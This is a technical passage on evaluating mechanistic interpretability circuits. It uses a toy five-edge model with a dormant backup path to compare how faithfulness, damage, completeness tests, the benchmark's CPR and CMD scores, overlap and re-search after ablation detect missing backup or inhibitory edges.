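The table gives the formulas' values for the five-edge model, where F(M) is 1 and F(∅) is 0. The primary path is input→primary→output, and the backup path is input→backup→output. The uninhibited circuit contains both paths but not primary→backup, the edge that keeps the backup inactive.

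| Circuit | Faithfulness | Damage | Output without the primary: circuit / model | Largest incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| primary path | 100% | 30% | 0 / 0.7 | 0.7 |
| backup path | 70% | 0% | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.0 |
| uninhibited circuit | 170% | 100% | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 |
| all five edges | 100% | 100% | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 |

Faithfulness cannot distinguish the primary path from the complete set of edges, but damage can, because the model keeps 70 percent of its output after losing the primary path. Damage also exposes the backup path, since removing that path from the intact model does not reduce its output. But removing the uninhibited circuit causes full damage, just as removing a complete circuit would. The uninhibited circuit's incompleteness is largest when K is empty, where it equals the circuit's faithfulness error.

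A completeness test that removes edges instead of components can reveal a missing backup only by cutting the signal before it reaches the backup. Cutting input→primary leaves the full model at 0.7 and the circuit at 0. Cutting primary→output reduces both to 0, so the gap is 0 and the missing backup stays hidden.

### Why a circuit can score above 100 percent

The uninhibited circuit scores 170 percent because the backup, with nothing suppressing it, adds its 0.7 to an output that is already complete. A score above 100 percent can mean that the search kept a backup but dropped the edge that normally suppresses it.

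Other omissions, such as leaving out the negative name movers, can also push the score too high. A researcher can put excluded edges back one at a time to see which ones lower the score, but must then work out whether each of those edges suppresses a backup or acts on the answer directly.

On a task where the model names the category of a word, Hanna and colleagues found a fully faithful circuit using EAP-IG with KL divergence, while circuits built from exact patching scores did much worse. They warn that the EAP-IG circuit may perform so well because it lacks important heads that work against the answer.

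A high average faithfulness score can also come from how the score is normalised. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tests whether a model expects a person next, as in "The victim was examined by the", or an inanimate cause, as in "The victim was blinded by the". In a variant whose answers were named entities, a circuit from Llama 3.2 3B had a faithfulness of 1.54, yet it chose correctly on only 95 percent of the prompts that the full model got right. Punzo and colleagues compute faithfulness for each pair of prompts and then average, which gives great weight to pairs that the model barely separates. GPT-2 small separates one of their example pairs by 0.093 and another by 3.741, so an excess of 0.1 in the circuit's output adds 108 percentage points to the first pair's score and 3 points to the second's. The 1.54 could therefore come from this weighting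 as well as from a missing inhibitory edge.

### The benchmark's two area scores

A faithfulness score also depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, presented in *MIB* (2025), therefore measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and combines the results into two scores. With f for faithfulness and C_k for the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges, they are

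CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help the model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable.

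In the five-edge model, we can add one edge at a time and give each of the five sizes equal weight:

| Order in which edges enter | Faithfulness at 1 to 5 edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| primary path, primary→backup, backup path | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| primary path, backup path, primary→backup | 0, 1, 1, 1.7, 1 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| backup path, primary path, primary→backup | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.7, 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

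CPR is highest for the order that puts the inhibitory edge last, and it is higher for the order that begins with the dormant backup than for the one that never overshoots. CMD ranks the three orders correctly. Neither score penalises a search for putting the backup's own edges last, because both compare the circuit only with the intact model.

The benchmark's procedure produces this contrast. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that it ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. A signed ranking puts the edges with the most negative scores last, so primary→backup comes last in the five-edge model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the same EAP-IG scores yielded a CPR of 2.49 and a CMD of 0.031. The circuits from the signed ranking thus averaged 249 percent faithfulness, while those from the absolute ranking were on average within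 about 3 percentage points of the model. In Gemma-2, the CPR on IOI reached 5.6.

Nikankin and colleagues found that an absolute ranking can also go wrong by selecting too many negative edges, so they reserved a minimum share of each circuit for positive ones. On the validation prompts for GPT-2 small, this lowered the CMD from 0.041 to 0.022. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which evaluates GIM, similarly objects to CMD because a method that correctly finds strong negative components adds them early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

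The five-edge model supports this objection. If we rank its edges by the absolute size of their exact effects, the inhibitory primary→backup edge is added second, before the primary has any input. The first two circuits output 0, and the CMD is 0.40, worse than if that edge had been added last. Hanna and colleagues' backward search from the output avoids this.

CMD also discards the direction of the error. A circuit with 170 percent faithfulness and one with 30 percent both contribute 0.7, although the first may lack an inhibitory edge and the second a supporting one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD alone to compare a gradient method called RelP with earlier methods on Llama 3.1. RelP came first on three tasks and second on the other two. The faithfulness curves would also show whether the circuits scored above or below 1.

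### Wang and colleagues' completeness test

The full model's logit difference is 3.56, and Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit differs from it by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance. They compared it with a simpler circuit that lacks the backup and negative name movers, along with some of the heads that detect repeated names. The simpler circuit differs from the full model by only 0.1, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would prefer it.

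The completeness test reverses this preference for some choices of K. A full test would cover all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. They drew ten random subsets, removed one class of heads at a time, and built ten more sets greedily by adding whichever head increased the gap most.

Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the model then performed much better than the circuit. Random sets reveal this easily because the circuit has few heads, and one random subset in eight contains all three name movers. Removing those three leaves the circuit with no heads to copy the name, while the model still has its backups.

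The 26-head circuit passed both of these tests but failed the greedy test. Some greedy sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Including the eight known backups therefore closes the most obvious gap but does not make the circuit complete.

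Their minimality score adds one component v back after removing others:

minimality = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

A component passes if this score is large for at least one K. In the five-edge model, the backup scores 0 when K is empty and 0.7 when K is the primary. Every head in the 26-head circuit scored at least 1 percent of the original logit difference for some K, which justifies keeping the backups. However, the test cannot reveal a backup that the search left out.

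### Tests that remove the whole circuit

Shi and colleagues evaluated known circuits with three statistical tests that avoid the search over subsets. They call this a key difference from Wang and colleagues' criteria, two of which require searching through possible circuits.

The localisation test, one of the three, removes the whole circuit from the model, so it can detect an omitted backup without requiring us to guess which heads to remove. The primary path in the five-edge model preserves the output and contains no unnecessary edge, but it fails localisation because the model keeps 0.7 without it. Adding the backup's edges makes the circuit pass localisation but fail minimality, because removing backup→output from the larger circuit changes nothing. No set of edges in this model meets all three criteria if we test minimality by removing one edge at a time from the circuit.

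A model with a dormant backup may have no circuit that passes all of these tests, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the search went wrong. Whether a circuit is minimal can also depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* describes a non-minimal circuit that becomes minimal when the researcher splits its nodes into smaller ones.

The damage from removing a circuit can be a misleading measure of its completeness when parts of the model work against the behaviour. Removing the 26 IOI heads did more damage than removing all 144 heads, so damage above 100 percent does not prove that a circuit is complete. Chen and colleagues' finding that combined searches give more complete circuits also relies on this measure, although they compare circuits of equal size.

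### The ablation changes the verdict

A circuit's faithfulness depends on which token positions it includes and what values replace ablated edges, as well as on whether edges or components are ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also tests these two choices on the docstring circuit, which assigns each edge to particular token positions. Restricting the circuit to those positions sharply lowered its faithfulness, while replacing edges with mean values instead of values from other prompts sharply raised it. For both the docstring and IOI circuits, scores varied a lot between individual prompts under every type of ablation.

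*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* treats the ablation as part of the task that the circuit has to perform, and so concludes that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. In the five-edge model, for example, suppose we replace the value of each excluded edge with its mean over equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts, so that an excluded edge from the primary carries 0.5. The output with every edge ablated is then 0.5, which becomes the new zero point for faithfulness.

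| Circuit | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, mean values |
|---|---|---|
| primary path | 100% | 100% |
| backup path | 70% | 0% |
| uninhibited circuit | 170% | 100% |

The mean value of 0.5 on primary→backup is just enough to keep the backup inactive. Mean ablation therefore correctly shows that the backup path contributes nothing in the intact model, but it also makes the uninhibited circuit look perfect. It also hides the omitted backup from the completeness test, because setting the primary to its mean leaves both the primary path and the full model at 0.5, so the gap between them is 0.

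The result also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. If only corrupted prompts were averaged, the primary's output would be 0 and the backup would respond fully. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name prompts, which removes the information about the right name and so can trigger backups.

An evaluation can also conceal a missing edge if it keeps edges outside the circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. In circuits that ACDC found in Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. In the five-edge model, it would restore the primary→backup edge to the uninhibited circuit, changing its score from 170 to 100 percent.

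A circuit can score well on average and still fail on particular prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) searched for the prompts on which three published circuits diverge most from the full model. The IOI and docstring circuits failed even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. A backup that matters on only a few prompts could cause such failures, but the experiment was not designed to identify the cause.

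### Overlap with another circuit

Comparing a circuit's components with those of a reference circuit is an alternative to measuring faithfulness, which depends heavily on the ablation. Hanna and colleagues tested how well this overlap predicts faithfulness across nine tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with at least 85 percent faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components or edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

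When a circuit found for one task was tested on another, its faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with the component overlap between the two tasks' circuits and 0.83 with their edge overlap. Most of this agreement comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common are rarely faithful to each other's tasks. At intermediate values, overlap does not reliably predict faithfulness. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category have a component overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit is 61 percent faithful on the country task, while the country circuit is only 20 percent faithful on the category task. Hanna and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger size of the category circuit, and partly to individual edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, that matter far more than others.

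The inhibitory edge in the five-edge model is another such edge. The uninhibited circuit shares four of the full model's five edges, an overlap of 0.8, but its output differs from the full model's by 0.7. The primary path has an overlap of only 0.4 but matches the full model's output exactly. Overlap can reveal a missing backup if somebody has already found that backup by other means and included it in the reference.

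### When KL divergence prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined whether faithfulness can be used to identify the better of two circuits that a search has already found. They ran four searches 30 times each on IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and a task in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms. The fourth search, Edge-SP, learns a mask over the edges. For each task, they compared only circuits of the same size.

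They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they replaced the values on the excluded edges with values from other prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, whether or not that answer was correct. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. The "worse" circuit in a pair is the one with the lower count, and the pair is misranked if that circuit scores better on KL divergence.

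| Search | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss in answers | Misranked, mean values | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The losses in the third column are small. Each circuit ran with three sets of replacement values on each of the 100 prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 percentage point is three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs must be near-ties, which KL divergence and answer counts can reasonably rank differently. The high misranking rates under zero ablation are more worrying, especially for Edge-SP, where the preferred circuit lost an average of 11.75 points. Switching to the logit difference or a probability difference did not solve the problem.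 With values from other prompts, these metrics misranked 16.4 and 17.6 percent of pairs across the four searches, compared with 18.0 percent for KL divergence.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion, in which components in the circuit receive replaced inputs and compute something they would not compute in the intact model. An activated backup is one example, though they do not single out backup components. To test the explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the intact model's values on some of the excluded edges. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored better on KL divergence, and the same restoration worked on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of excluded edges was enough.

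The selected pairs all had a persistent misranking and a loss of at least half a point, and the search tried up to 50 restorations for each. The main results do not report how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking, which is the control needed here. So the experiment supports context distortion as a cause of misranking in these pairs but does not measure what share of all misrankings it causes.

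Answer counts would not detect any of the backup errors in the five-edge model. If the model chooses the right name whenever the output is positive, all four circuits agree with it on every clean prompt. The distance from the model's output distinguishes the backup path and the uninhibited circuit, so a score like KL divergence works better here. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the answers without recovering the mechanism.

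Restoring the intact values is more useful for this purpose. If we set primary→backup to 1, its value in the intact model, the uninhibited circuit falls from 1.7 to 1. The backup path falls from 0.7 to 0, because the backup contributes nothing when it receives its normal input. The primary path stays at 1. Restoration can therefore reveal an overrated backup but not an omitted one. Geng and colleagues also caution that restored values may supply information the circuit could not compute itself, so they use restoration for diagnosis and not as a new faithfulness score.

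### Removing a circuit and searching again

The most direct way to look for an omitted backup is to remove the circuit and repeat the search. Punzo and colleagues did this with EAP-IG in four models. For each model, they took the smallest circuit whose clean values restored at least 85 percent of the preference for a person when copied into a corrupted run. They then removed either the whole circuit or only its 20 highest-scoring connections, and ran EAP-IG on what was left.

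| Model | Faithfulness of the model without the top 20 | Best new circuit without the top 20 | Best new circuit without the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.00043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.00018 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

They conclude that the models contain no strong, compact backup circuit for this behaviour, or at least none that their method can find. Redundancy could still be spread over many edges, or finding it could require a different objective.

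The state in which the second search takes its gradients is important, and Punzo and colleagues do not specify it. They may have ablated the removed edges while computing the new scores, or they may only have excluded those edges from the new ranking. In the five-edge model, the two procedures give different EAP-IG scores after we remove the primary path:

| Gradients from | input→backup | primary→backup | backup→output |
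|---|---|---|---|
| the intact model | 0.175 | −0.175 | 0 |
| the model without the primary path | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the primary path stays ablated during scoring, the two highest-scoring edges form the complete backup path, which outputs 0.7. If the gradients come from the intact model instead, the two highest-scoring edges both lead into the backup, and the new circuit outputs 0. A search that uses intact-model gradients can therefore miss a backup that would compensate for the ablation.

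But the question matters less for the top 20 connections, because the first column of results comes from ablating them in the full model and letting everything else respond. Any backup that could replace the whole set would have raised these numbers, whatever score EAP-IG gave it. The best new circuits do hardly better than the model as a whole, so the second search adds little to what the ablation shows.

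This is good evidence that nothing replaces the 20 connections together, but it does not rule out backups for individual components among them. The connection from the input to the first MLP is one of the highest-scoring in these models, and cutting it deprives both primary components and backups later in the model of information about the verb. Similarly, corrupting the input signal in the five-edge model makes the output 0 even though the backup works perfectly.

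Removing the whole circuit is even less selective. It deletes 3,188 edges in GPT-2 small and 42,230 in Llama, and these could easily include the edges of partly active backups. A better test would ablate only the later components that write the answer, keep the early connections intact, and recompute the scores in that state. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in much the same way.

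### Which score detects which error

The table shows the results for the five-edge model. Ablated edges take corrupted values unless stated otherwise. CPR and CMD score a ranking of edges, so their entries refer to rankings that produce the error.

| Score or test | Dormant backup omitted | Backup returned instead of the primary | Edge that suppresses the backup omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | no: 100% | partly: 70% | yes: 170% |
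| Faithfulness, mean values | no: 100% | yes: 0% | no: 100% |
| Damage | yes: 30% | yes: 0% | no: 100% |
| Incompleteness | yes, if K cuts the primary's signal to the backup | yes, if K contains the backup | yes, even with K empty |
| CPR | no | no: can exceed the score of a better order | no: rewards the error |
| CMD | no | yes | yes, but not the direction of the error |
| Overlap with a reference | only if the reference contains the backup | yes, if the reference contains the primary | only if the reference lists edges |
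| Agreement with the model's answers | no | no | no |
| Restoring intact values | no | yes: falls to 0 | yes: falls to 1 |
| Second search after removing the circuit | yes, if scored with the circuit ablated | yes: finds the primary path | no |
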